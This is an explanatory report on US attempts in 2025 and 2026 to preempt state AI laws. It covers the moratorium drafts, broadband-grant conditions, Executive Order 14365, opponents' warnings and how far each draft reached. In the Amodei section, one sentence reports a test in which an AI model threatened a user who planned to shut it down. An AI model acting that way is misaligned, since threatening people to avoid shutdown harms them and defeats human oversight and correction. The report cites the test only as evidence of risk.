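# Warnings that federal preemption would end state oversight of AI, and how they fared

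## Who can regulate AI in the United States, and what preemption means

In the United States, both the federal government and the states can regulate artificial intelligence. The states have a general power, called the police power, to legislate for public health, safety and welfare. Congress has only the powers listed in the Constitution, but its power over interstate commerce is broad enough to cover almost any AI product on the national market. When federal and state law conflict, federal law displaces state law, which is called preemption.

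During 2025 and 2026, members of Congress and President Donald Trump's White House tried several times to stop states from regulating AI. The best-known attempt was the moratorium, a 2025 proposal to bar states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, later shortened to five. Opponents warned that a ban would eliminate the only AI rules in force without replacing them. How far they were right depends a good deal on which state laws a federal ban can cover and who has the power to impose one.

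### Three ways to displace a state law

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land", even when state law conflicts with it. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a primer for members of Congress, divides preemption cases into express preemption and two kinds of implied preemption, conflict and field.

Express preemption means that Congress has said in a statute that federal law displaces state law. In the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, Congress forbade states to enforce any law "related to a price, route, or service of an air carrier", and the Supreme Court later held that this barred state officials from policing how airlines advertise their fares. How much state law is displaced can depend on small differences in wording. The Court reads "related to" broadly, but it reads "covering", the word Congress chose for railway safety,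 to displace state law only where federal rules substantially take over its subject. When Congress applied the airline language to trucking in 1994, it added the phrase "with respect to the transportation of property", which was enough to keep a car owner's claims against a towing company over the storage and disposal of the car from being preempted.

Conflict preemption needs no such clause and arises when nobody could obey both laws at once. In the Court's hypothetical example, federal law bans selling avocados with more than 7% oil, and state law bans selling those with less than 8%. A grocer could not legally sell any avocado, so federal law would override the state rule. Federal law also overrides a state law that obstructs what Congress set out to achieve. That test is looser, and Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch have called on the Court to abandon it.

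In field preemption, Congress takes over a whole subject, and states cannot make their own rules on it, even ones that agree with the federal rules. Nuclear safety is such a field, so a state cannot write its own radiation rules for a power plant. But a preempted field is often narrower than it looks. In 1983 the Supreme Court upheld a California law that barred new nuclear plants until there was somewhere to put the spent fuel, because it accepted that the state was worried about the plants' economics rather than their safety.

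In all of these cases, judges ask what Congress intended. The Supreme Court has sometimes presumed that Congress did not mean to override the states' police power, but Adkins and colleagues show that it has done so inconsistently. Since a 2016 decision, several federal appeals courts have held that this presumption no longer applies to express preemption clauses. Courts would therefore probably rely heavily on the exact text of any ban on state AI laws, and of any exceptions to it.

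Congress can regulate people and companies, but it cannot give orders to state legislatures. The airline clause is worded like an order to the states, and the Court has upheld it because in effect it gives airlines a right to operate free of state rules on fares and routes. A ban on state AI laws would likewise have to give a right to the companies that make or use AI.

Supporters of preemption generally argue that national businesses need one set of rules and that federal agencies have more expertise than state legislatures and juries. Critics answer that states can try out policies and are closer to their voters, and that state courts compensate people whom federal regulators overlooked. Both sides of the AI dispute used these older arguments.

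### What is left after preemption

When federal law displaces a state rule, what replaces it varies. Sometimes Congress sets only a minimum standard. The federal hazardous waste statute, for instance, lets states impose requirements "more stringent" than the federal ones, so a company must meet the same minimum everywhere and a higher one in some states.

A federal standard can also be a maximum, and it can take a lawsuit to find out whether it is. In the 1980s the Department of Transportation let carmakers choose among several kinds of passive restraint, including airbags. An injured driver later sued Honda under state law for selling a car without a driver's airbag. The Supreme Court rejected the claim in 2000 because the department had wanted a mix of devices, partly to hold down costs and partly to let the public get used to airbags, and a state jury's verdict against Honda would have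 undone that choice. In 2011 the Court allowed a similar suit against Mazda over a rear seatbelt. The federal rule had again given manufacturers an option, but regulators had offered it for fairly minor reasons of design and cost.

Congress can also bar state rules without setting any of its own. In 1978 it removed most federal economic controls on domestic airlines and prohibited the states from imposing their own, because it wanted competition to set fares. Federal safety regulation of aircraft continued. The 2025 moratorium would similarly have held back state AI laws without enacting a federal AI standard. But many of those state laws dealt with safety and deception, where competition is a less obvious substitute for a rule.

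State oversight of AI also depends heavily on generally applicable law, which covers AI only because it covers everyone, such as consumer protection statutes and the rules on negligence and public nuisance. Courts are more reluctant to find that Congress displaced such law. In 2015 the Supreme Court allowed state antitrust claims against natural gas pipelines, a heavily federal field, because the antitrust law applied to all businesses rather than targeting gas companies. In an earlier case, over a nuclear worker contaminated with plutonium, the Court found it "difficult to believe" that Congress would take away every legal remedy from injured people without saying so. These are only tendencies in the case law, and Congress can still displace general law if it says so clearly enough.

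### Why an executive order is not enough

An executive order is a president's instruction to federal officials. It cannot by itself void a state statute, because preemption must rest on the Constitution or a law passed by Congress. The Supreme Court restated this rule in April 2026 in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp*, a case unrelated to AI. Winston Hencely, a soldier injured by a suicide bomber at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, sued the military contractor responsible for supervising the bomber, and lower courts held that federal law preempted the suit. Six justices disagreed. Justice Thomas wrote for them that there is "no federal pre-emption in vacuo", meaning without a basis in the Constitution or a valid statute.

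Federal agencies can preempt state law through regulations, but only where Congress has given them the authority. The Brennan Center's *Trump's AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025) points out that Congress has delegated no such power over state AI laws to the president. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, wrote that the order Trump signed on 11 December 2025 "does not, and could not" preempt any state AI law. Trump did not claim otherwise. In the White House's *Executive Order 14365—Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he told federal officials to challenge state laws in court and to press states in other ways, and wrote that his administration "must act with the Congress" to get a national standard.

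Even a valid federal law does not repeal a state statute by itself. The law firm Ropes & Gray advises companies that they must keep complying with state AI laws until a court invalidates them. A company can raise preemption as a defence when a state takes action against it, or sue the responsible state official beforehand if the threat of enforcement is credible. The federal government can also sue a state directly. The firm suggests that the government might struggle to show standing in a case about AI, because Trump concedes in his order that no national standard exists yet.

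### Broadband money and the budget shortcut

The federal government can also put pressure on states through grants. A grant condition leaves a state's law valid, but the state can lose money by keeping it. In the AI dispute, the money came from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme, whose only connection with AI is that people use AI over the internet. Congress created the programme in 2021 with $42.45 billion to bring high-speed internet to places without it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) Program* (2025), the shares of the 56 states and territories ranged from $27.1 million for the US Virgin Islands to $3.3 billion for Texas.

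BEAD gave federal officials leverage because states need approval to draw their share of the money. Each state must submit plans to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department. By August 2025, nearly four years after Congress approved the money, none of it had reached a construction project. In June 2025 the agency had rewritten the rules, made every state revise its plans and withdrawn its approval of "non-deployment" spending, which covers anything other than building networks. It later estimated the savings from these changes at $21 billion (NTIA, *Assistant Secretary Arielle Roth Announces 50 BEAD Final Proposals Approved*, 2026). About half of the programme's money was therefore left over, and federal officials had yet to decide what states could do with it.

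The moratorium reached the Senate in a reconciliation bill, a type of budget bill that can pass with a simple majority. Most contested bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate, but the Congressional Budget Act of 1974 limits debate on reconciliation bills to 20 hours. Legislators are therefore tempted to add provisions unrelated to the budget. The Congressional Research Service's *The Reconciliation Process* (2026) describes the main safeguard, the Byrd rule, which lets any senator object to a provision that does not change federal spending or revenue, or changes them only incidentally. If the presiding officer upholds the objection, the provision is removed and the rest of the bill proceeds. Overriding the rule takes 60 votes, the same number needed to end debate on an ordinary bill.

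A ban on state AI laws alone has no obvious effect on the federal budget. It is much easier to argue that a condition on federal broadband grants has one, which probably explains why, as Bullock recounts, the moratorium's backers turned to the BEAD broadband grant program in June 2025.

### The rules in force in spring 2025

When the House took up the moratorium in May 2025, the United States had no general federal law on AI. Older federal laws still applied, including the ban on unfair and deceptive business practices that the Federal Trade Commission enforces. The closest thing to a national AI policy had been President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which required developers of the largest models to report safety-test results to the government. Trump revoked it in January 2025 and, as the law firm Pillsbury notes, replaced it with Executive Order 14179, on removing barriers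 to American leadership in AI.

No state had a law governing frontier AI either, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Legislators usually identify these models by the computing power used to train them or by the developer's revenue. California's legislature had passed a bill on them, SB 1047, in 2024. If a model cost more than $100 million to train, the bill would have required its developer to adopt a safety plan and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it singled out models by cost and size without considering how risky their uses were.

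The states had a large and uneven collection of narrower laws, some older than the current technology. *AI Regulation and Federalism* (Gundani, 2025) includes Illinois's 2008 law on biometric data, which requires consent before a company collects something like a face scan and led to a $650 million settlement with Facebook. Illinois also required employers to get an applicant's consent before using AI to assess a video interview. Tennessee protected musicians against voice cloning in 2024. South Dakota restricted deepfakes in election advertising, and Utah regulated chatbots, as did Illinois and Nevada later in 2025; TechSpot counts these among the kinds of law that the White House later threatened.

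Colorado enacted the broadest statute in May 2024. It requires those who use AI in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing or health care to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination, but it had not yet taken effect in spring 2025. Ropes & Gray reports that every state introduced AI legislation during 2025 and that 38 adopted some.

### Main events since May 2025

- May 2025: The House passes a reconciliation bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, with a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.
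- June 2025: NTIA rewrites the BEAD rules; senators tie the moratorium to BEAD money and later float a five-year version.
- 1 July 2025: The Senate votes 99–1 to strike the moratorium.
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, a California transparency law for frontier developers.
- November 2025: A draft executive order against state AI laws leaks.
- Early December 2025: An attempt to put a similar ban into the annual defence bill fails, as recounted in WBHM's *Trump is trying to preempt state AI laws via an executive order*.
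- 11 December 2025: Trump signs Executive Order 14365.
- 9 February 2026: NTIA announces that it has approved 50 of the 56 final BEAD plans.
- 22 April 2026: The Supreme Court decides *Hencely v. Fluor*.
- 4 June 2026: Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, release a draft bill with a three-year preemption of state laws, covered in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
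- 4 September 2026: NTIA says that further guidance on non-deployment spending is not coming right away, according to Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026).

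## What the opponents of preemption warned of, and what would count as being right

A House committee approved the moratorium on 14 May 2025, and the first objections reached Congress within two days. Over the next six weeks, attorneys general, state legislators, governors, campaign groups and the head of an AI company publicly argued against it. Many of them wrote again in November, when Republican leaders revived the idea. Most opponents wrote about scams, deepfakes and harm to children, and few mentioned the most capable AI systems, so it would be unfair to judge every signatory by the most alarming version of the argument.

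### The letters of May and June 2025

State attorneys general, who enforce consumer protection law in their states, wrote to Congress on 16 May to oppose the ban. An article on Mondaq, a site for law firms' commentary, counts 44 of them, but the Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Joins Bipartisan Letter to Congress Opposing Budget Amendment* (2025) lists 40, from 37 states, the District of Columbia and two territories. The Tennessee Attorney General, a Republican, led the letter with colleagues from Colorado, New Hampshire and Vermont. According to *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, in the newsletter Obsolete, the group warned that the ban would nullify passed and proposed laws against explicit AI images, deceptive deepfakes, discriminatory rent-setting software and automated scam calls.

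Three days later, 141 organisations signed *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), a letter that the campaign group Demand Progress organised and the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) published. The signatories included trade unions, civil rights groups, arts bodies and the national association of school superintendents. They called the moratorium a "total immunity provision" and argued that a company could deliberately design a harmful algorithm without being held accountable.

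The state legislators' letter followed on 3 June (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2025). MacKenzie, in *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption*, counts 260 signatories from all 50 states: 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent. Brandon Guffey, a Republican in South Carolina's House, and Liz Larson, a Democrat in South Dakota's Senate, signed first. The legislators based much of their case on Congress's record. In a passage quoted in *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*, they pointed to "the long absence of federal action" on privacy and social media, and objected to freezing state law until Congress acted on AI.

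Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, published his objection in the *New York Times* on 5 June. He was worried about the models themselves, and CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* recounts his example, an internal test in which Anthropic's newest model threatened a user who planned to shut it down. Amodei thought AI could change the world fundamentally within two years and wrote that "in 10 years, all bets are off" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). He had some sympathy for companies facing many different state laws but called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument".

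Amodei instead wanted a federal transparency standard for developers of the most capable models, according to Edwards (2025) in *In 10 years, all bets are off*. Some developers, including Anthropic, already published their safety policies, but no federal statute required them to. The standard would therefore have been less of a burden for Anthropic than for some rivals. A year later, however, Amodei wrote that transparency laws and similar measures "are not enough".

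On 27 June, four days before the Senate vote, 17 Republican governors asked congressional leaders to take the ban out of the budget bill. They praised the rest of the bill and endorsed Trump's goal of American AI dominance, so their letter was hard to attribute to hostility towards the president. They wanted to keep modest laws, such as Arkansas's prohibition on sexually explicit AI images of real people and Utah's requirement that businesses disclose when a customer is dealing with an AI.

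### The second round, from November 2025

In November, House Republican leaders considered adding a ban to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill. About 255 organisations signed Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025) on 19 November. Much of its text repeats the May letter word for word, so it mainly added signatures rather than new arguments.

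State legislators wrote again on 24 November. The press release about their letter is headlined *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*, but the 176 Democrats, 103 Republicans and one independent it counts add up to 280. Republicans made up just over a third of the signatories, down from half in June. Trump had by then endorsed the ban, which may explain some of the drop. Sen. Markey's office noted his endorsement in a letter urging Senate Democrats to oppose the whole defence bill if it contained a ban. On 25 November, the National Association of Attorneys General sent a letter from 36 of its members.

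By that time a draft of Trump's executive order had leaked. On 26 November, 81 House Democrats objected to the order and the defence bill provision in a letter that Rep. Matsui's office (2025) published. They feared that the administration would "coerce states, by threatening federal funding, into abandoning enforcement". One of the 81 was Lori Trahan, who later released the June 2026 preemption draft with Jay Obernolte. The letter objected to a ban with no meaningful federal protections in place, so signing it did not commit her to opposing every form of preemption.

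Trump signed the order on 11 December. Six days later, 23 attorneys general filed *Reply Comments of the States* (California Attorney General, 2025) with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which had asked in September whether state AI laws were obstructing telecommunications services. They replied that AI is now part of so much ordinary software that a power to preempt all oversight of it would have absurd results, such as letting a federal agency stop a state court from disciplining a lawyer who filed a brief full of invented citations. Two of the 23 were Republicans, according to Kelley Drye's *New Executive Order Targets State AI Laws*.

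In the latest of these letters, on 16 June 2026, 203 legislators from 42 states asked Congress to reject the preemption provision in the Obernolte–Trahan draft, according to *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026), from State Senator Michael Moore's office. The provision covers state laws on the development of AI models and is narrower than the 2025 moratorium.

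### The five claims

Nearly all of these people made the *scope claim*, that a federal ban would void most state AI law, including consumer and child protection. The civil society groups went furthest, arguing that even generally applicable law, such as discrimination law, would stay valid but become hard to enforce, because without state transparency rules a regulator might never learn enough about an AI system to bring a case.

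The *gap claim* is that Congress would not replace the state rules it removed with federal ones. The governors complained that states would be waiting for "as-yet-unwritten regulations". The letters tend not to separate the claim's two parts. The first is that the bill contained no replacement rules, which anyone could check by reading it. The second is a prediction that Congress would pass none during the following ten years. The legislators' argument from privacy and social media is relevant only to the prediction.

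Amodei came closest to stating the *frontier claim*, that the developers of frontier AI would face no binding rules. The attorneys general, state legislators and governors who wrote in 2025 concentrated on consumer harms and did not make this claim. The civil society groups touched on it in one sentence, a list that begins with rents and ends with cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and the production of biological weapons. The claim became more common once there were state laws on frontier AI that preemption could override. The House Democrats praised California's SB 53 in November 2025, and in 2026 an article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, said that the White House's plan to preempt state regulation of frontier development while discouraging federal oversight would leave "a dangerous governance gap".

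The *deterrence claim* is that threats of lawsuits and lost funds would stop states from legislating even without a valid ban. It became prominent when the executive order appeared. Route Fifty's *States will keep pushing AI laws despite Trump's efforts to stop them* (2025) quotes Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, as saying that the order's intent was "to chill any actual oversight". Hall did not predict that the order would succeed, and said he could not imagine that legislators would stop trying to regulate AI. A consultant to opponents of the 2025 moratorium told Obsolete that the industry had first hoped to make state lawmakers second-guess their bills, and that this had already failed by June 2025.

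Finally, the *recurrence claim* is that a defeated ban would return in other bills or by executive action. Before the Senate voted, some opponents told Obsolete they worried that John Thune, the Republican leader there, might restore the ban through a last-minute amendment if senators removed it. By November the ban was already returning, and the groups that wrote on the 19th called the defence bill plan "yet another egregious attempt".

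| Date | Who wrote | Claims | What they wrote about frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2025 | 40 attorneys general | scope, gap | nothing |
| 19 May 2025 | 141 organisations | scope, gap | one sentence on cyberattacks and biological weapons |
| 3 June 2025 | 260 state legislators | scope, gap | nothing |
| 5 June 2025 | Amodei | scope, gap, frontier | the main subject |
| 27 June 2025 | 17 Republican governors | scope, gap | nothing |
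| 19 November 2025 | about 255 organisations | scope, gap, recurrence | the same sentence as in May |
| 24 November 2025 | 280 state legislators | scope | nothing |
| 25 November 2025 | 36 attorneys general | scope | nothing |
| 26 November 2025 | 81 House Democrats | scope, gap, deterrence, recurrence | praise for SB 53 |
| 17 December 2025 | 23 attorneys general | scope | nothing |
| 16 June 2026 | 203 state legislators | gap, frontier | opposition to preempting laws on model development |

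### "No federal backstop" and "no rules at all"

The same claim could be careful or sweeping, depending on the writer and the audience. Amodei put it carefully, writing that without a plan for federal action, the moratorium would mean "no ability for states to act, and no national policy as a backstop". Jim Steyer, head of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, made much the same point after the vote, saying the ban would have stopped states from protecting people while "offering nothing in return at the federal level" (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*).

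Other opponents made stronger claims. The attorneys general of Maryland and Tennessee used the same sentence in their press releases, predicting that the moratorium "will leave AI entirely unregulated at any level", but the letter they were announcing does not contain it. Megan Garcia, who had sued a chatbot company over her son's suicide, wrote that AI companies would be able to sell dangerous products "with no rules and no accountability". The governors objected to a provision that would "strip the right of any state to regulate this technology in any way".

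These versions have different implications for what Congress should do. Someone who objects to a missing federal backstop could accept preemption if Congress supplied one. When the legislators' letter came out, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that preempting a targeted set of state laws was open to debate if a federal framework came with it. The 23 attorneys general also told the FCC to leave the question to Congress. Supporters of preemption, who wanted one national rule in place of a patchwork, were not far from this position. The sweeping version leaves less room for compromise. It is also easier to refute, because a single surviving law that covers AI would make "no rules" false.

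### How the claims form a slippery slope

A slippery-slope argument opposes a first step because that step would lead, through intermediate ones, to an outcome that few people want. None of the letters sets out the whole slope, but the claims fit together into one:

1. Congress bars the states from enforcing AI laws. The recurrence claim belongs here, because it says that supporters will keep trying until they succeed. So does the deterrence claim, which offers another way to start down the slope: threats could do the work of a ban that Congress never passes.
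2. State AI laws stop operating, including those on consumer and child protection. This is the scope claim.
3. Congress puts nothing in their place. This is the gap claim.
4. The developers of the most capable systems face no binding rules. This is the frontier claim, and the end of the slope.

An argument like this is weaker than its individual steps, because all of them have to happen. If, for illustration, each of the four steps has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the chance that all four happen is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%, so a reader can find every step likely and still think the outcome less likely than not.

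Repeated attempts make it more likely that a ban will eventually pass. If each attempt has a 20% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of three passes is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. This assumes that the attempts are independent, which they probably are not, since a 99–1 defeat might put off some legislators and teach others to write a better bill. But the calculation does show why opponents cared so much about recurrence, since they had to defeat every attempt to prevent a ban.

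More has to be true for the last step than for the first three. No state had a frontier AI law in May 2025, so the frontier laws lost would have been ones that states had yet to pass, such as SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, a bill on safety testing for powerful models that cleared the legislature in June 2025. Developers would face no binding rules at all only if negligence law and other general law were also unavailable or ineffective against them. Someone can therefore accept the scope and gap claims but reject the frontier claim.

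### When a warning counts as right

Most of these warnings were conditional predictions that the states would lose their AI laws if Congress passed the ban. Such a prediction would be wrong only if Congress passed the ban and the states kept their laws anyway. Congress has not passed the ban, so the predictions in the scope, gap and frontier claims are untested and cannot yet be counted as right.

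The ban's defeat does not show whether the people who warned of it were right. If a town repairs a dam because an engineer says it will burst, the dam's survival does not show whether the engineer was right. The 99–1 vote is also a poor guide to how many senators believed the warnings. Brown and O'Brien report that Ted Cruz, the ban's main champion in the Senate, himself voted to remove it after his compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, collapsed.

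Even an untested warning can be exaggerated. An opponent overstated the case if the proposed text would not have done what they said, whether or not the bill passed. Each warning has to be compared with the text as it stood that day, because the moratorium kept changing. By the time the governors wrote, the Senate version applied only to states that took a share of $500 million in new broadband money. A state could have turned down the money and kept its laws, so "any state" was too strong for the Senate version, though it was accurate for the one the House had passed.

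The deterrence and recurrence claims do not depend on a ban becoming law, and the record since 2025 can at least partly settle them. Recurrence is easier to check, since a revived ban appears in a bill or an order. Checking deterrence requires comparing what legislators did with what they would have done without the threats. A state that passes ten AI laws under pressure might otherwise have passed fifteen, and a governor who vetoes a bill may have had other reasons.

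Maryland and Tennessee, for example, warned in their press releases that AI would be left "entirely unregulated at any level" if Congress enacted the moratorium. Congress did not enact it, so nobody can observe what would have happened. The attorneys general may well have helped prevent it, and the fact that state AI laws remained in force does not count against them.

The text of the bill gives them less support. It barred states from enforcing laws "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems". It did not repeal federal law, so the Federal Trade Commission could still have pursued a company for deceiving customers about an AI product. It probably also left much state law in force. Five days after the attorneys general wrote, Gorecki, Chun and Singer (2025) concluded in *Bipartisan Coalition of State AGs Oppose Federal Effort*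 that the ban did not appear to touch neutral laws of general applicability. The civil society groups reasonably argued that such laws are hard to enforce against systems that nobody outside the company can inspect. But "entirely unregulated" was an exaggeration, because laws that are hard to enforce are still regulation.

The sentence just before it in both press releases holds up better. The two offices wrote that the ban would strip away state protections "without replacing them with a viable federal regulatory framework", which correctly described the bill. The implied prediction that Congress would have left the gap open for ten years is untested, although Congress's conduct before and after the vote is some evidence of how likely that was.

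## How much state law the 2025 moratorium would have stopped

Whether the moratorium supports the scope claim, that a federal ban would void most state AI law, depends on the version. Republicans in Congress published at least five versions between 13 May and 29 June 2025. Three matter most: the one the House passed, the one Senate Republicans released on 5 June, and the compromise that Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz reached two days before the Senate voted.

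### The House bill

The moratorium was subsection (c) of section 43201 of the House's budget bill. The subsections before it gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernise federal computer systems, partly with commercial AI, which gave the ban some connection to the budget. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that supports AI legislation, reproduces the wording in its *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025). For ten years, no state or "political subdivision", such as a city or county, could enforce any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems "entered into interstate commerce".

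The moratorium banned enforcement, so it covered existing laws as well as new ones. States could still have passed AI laws, but in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, thought it unlikely that they would if they could not enforce them. The moratorium would also have stopped cities from enforcing their own rules, including bans in San Francisco, Philadelphia and Minneapolis on landlords using AI to set rents.

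House Republicans added the words about interstate commerce shortly before the floor vote, and opponents of the ban disagreed about their effect. In *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, a paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Haykel (2025) thought states could probably still have governed how their own agencies use AI. Cantwell thought they could have done so only for systems they developed themselves. Cantwell's reading fits the words better, because a product that an agency buys from a national vendor has presumably entered interstate commerce. On that reading, Maryland could no longer have enforced its law barring agencies from buying AI systems that fail the state's requirements.

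The bill's definitions covered far more than chatbots. An AI system was any tool that operates "in whole or in part" using AI, so a single AI feature brought in the whole product. An automated decision system could be any process derived from statistical modelling or data analytics, with or without AI, that produces a score, classification or recommendation and so influences or replaces a human decision. An ordinary credit score fits that description, and the ranking of posts in a social media feed arguably does too. Haykel concluded that the ban could possibly have stopped New York from enforcing its limits on addictive feeds for children, even though such laws did not appear to be the target.

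The bill then listed the laws that states could still enforce. One exception covered laws whose "primary purpose and effect" was to remove legal obstacles to AI, or to speed up licensing, zoning, procurement and similar processes in ways that helped companies adopt it. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws* (2025) that this exception made the ban especially hard to interpret. Utah's 2024 AI act, for example, created an office of AI policy but also required businesses to disclose their use of chatbots, so a court would have had to decide which was its main purpose or treat the two parts separately.

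The most disputed exception was for generally applicable law. A state could still have imposed requirements on AI, from documentation to civil liability, if they came from federal law or from a general state law that applied "in the same manner" to other systems that "provide comparable functions". For example, a state that required every lender to explain why it had refused a loan could have enforced this rule against lenders that used AI, as long as it held lenders with older software to the same rule.

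The Senate Commerce Committee's *Ten Years of Total Immunity*, an unsigned briefing by opponents of the ban, calls this condition an "unsolvable paradox". AI usually replaces a person rather than an older system, and the bill defined AI so broadly that hardly any older system would be left for comparison. The briefing concludes that a state could not have enforced its speed limits against a self-driving car.

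A court would probably have rejected that conclusion. The exceptions mattered only for laws that regulate AI, so a speed limit, which regulates driving, would not have needed one. Judges are also reluctant to find that Congress has abolished ordinary legal remedies without saying so, as in the Supreme Court's plutonium case. The briefing's point about lawsuits is stronger, because the drafters included "civil liability" in the list of requirements that states could not impose on AI, and so evidently meant to stop some lawsuits.

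The drafters also joined the conditions with "and". On a literal reading, a law would have had to meet all of them to be exempt, so a state could have applied its negligence law to an AI company only if the main purpose of that law were to promote AI. Haykel treats the conditions as separate exceptions, and so does *Which Laws Would the AI Moratorium Block (If It Survives)?* (2025), an analysis by MultiState, a company that tracks state legislation. A court would probably have agreed, because the general-law exception would otherwise have been almost useless.

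The last exception covered any provision "to the extent that the violation of such provision carries a criminal penalty". The text that the House committee approved did not include it. A committee spokesperson told IAPP, the news service of an association for privacy professionals, that Republicans added it after talking to consumer protection groups, partly to protect enforcement of laws against child sexual abuse material.

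The House bill exempted state laws only "to the extent" that they carried criminal penalties, so it would have blocked parts of some laws and spared the rest. Virginia had made it a crime to use deepfakes for fraud or defamation and had also let victims sue. Under the bill, prosecutors could still have brought charges, but victims might have lost their right to damages. The exception also seems to have contained a large loophole, since a legislature could have kept almost any AI law in force by making violations a misdemeanour.

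### The Senate version and the broadband money

Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, released a different version on 5 June. The Transparency Coalition's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025) reprints the text. The draft placed the moratorium in the law that governs BEAD, the federal broadband programme, and added $500 million that states could spend on broadband or AI infrastructure.

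Cruz left the ban almost unchanged but rewrote two exceptions. General laws no longer had to treat AI like "comparable" systems to be exempt, and the draft listed "a body of common law" as an example of general law. Judges develop common law through cases, and it includes most negligence law, so this change did much to answer the fear that injured people could not sue.

The Senate draft dropped the House bill's exception for criminal penalties. The Center for American Progress argues that the draft could have preempted a Utah law that expanded the definition of child sexual abuse material to include AI-generated images. That depends on whether a law against making or sharing an image "regulates" an AI system. Haykel, discussing Wisconsin's rules on deepfakes in political advertising, noted that a court might distinguish between a system and what it produces. But without the House bill's clear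 exception, prosecutors would have had to win that argument in court.

The reach of the Senate version also depended on which states it bound, and its critics disagreed about this. The Center for American Progress argued that the ban applied to every state, because the sentence containing it did not mention money, and that the loss of BEAD funds was only a way of enforcing it. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, a commentary for the legal research group LawAI, read a later draft as binding states that took a share of the new $500 million. Those states could have lost their existing BEAD awards as well. Even a state that refused the new money was at some risk, because federal officials could have withdrawn its existing award for another reason, such as wasteful spending, and attached the moratorium when they paid it out again.

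Cruz then changed the draft once more, apparently at the request of the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the Byrd rule. Bullock (2025) concluded in *The AI moratorium* that states could now clearly avoid the ban by refusing the new money. A state that accepted it and later broke the moratorium, even by accident, could still have lost its whole BEAD award. The new fund came to about $9 million for each of the 56 states and territories if divided equally, compared with about $758 million each from the original programme, so a state that valued its AI laws had good reason to decline the new money.

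In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*, Cantwell warned that states would not really have a choice, because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could refuse to approve a state's broadband plan unless the state took the new money. This was plausible, since the department had just made every state revise its plan, but the draft did not require Lutnick to do it.

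If states did remain free to refuse the money, the Senate version would have stopped much less state law than the House's. Bullock noted that wealthy states keen on regulation, such as California and New York, could refuse it while poorer and more rural states accepted. Companies would then have faced AI laws in some of their biggest markets and none in many smaller ones, even though supporters wanted the moratorium in order to end such a patchwork.

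In the states that accepted, companies could probably have enforced the ban themselves. Bullock and Arnold compared its wording with that of the Airline Deregulation Act, under which courts have let private parties sue to stop states from enforcing preempted laws. A state would therefore have had little protection even if the Commerce Department had promised restraint.

### The Blackburn–Cruz compromise

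Blackburn objected to the moratorium largely because of Tennessee's law against voice cloning. The text she and Cruz agreed on at the end of June shortened the ban to five years and named several kinds of general law that states could still enforce, including laws on deceptive business practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material and the protection of a person's "name, image, voice, or likeness". But it exempted only laws that address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

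The argument over the compromise was mostly about whether those words limited the whole list. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, thought they did, partly because of where a comma was placed. They also argued that it makes little sense to apply a burden test only to common law, which is general by nature and unlikely to fall mainly on AI. A law against AI voice copies, such as Tennessee's, is much more likely to fall mainly on AI. On this reading, Tennessee's law would probably have failed the test, so Blackburn's deal would not have protected the law she had negotiated to save.

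The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that supported the moratorium, rejects this interpretation in *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*. R Street argues that the list only spelled out what earlier drafts had already allowed, and that states were more likely to stretch the general-law exception to regulate AI under another name. Some states might well have tried that, but R Street does not explain what the burden test was for if it did not limit the exemptions.

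The compromise was harsher than the 5 June draft in one respect, as the union federation AFL-CIO noted in a statement that the Senate Commerce Committee published. The draft exempted common law without a burden test, but under the compromise a company could have argued that a negligence claim placed too heavy a burden on its AI. Cantwell expected social media companies to use this argument against thousands of pending lawsuits over harm to children and other consumers. She also wrote that plaintiffs would have to prove the burden was acceptable, although the exemption clause does not specify which side must prove this.

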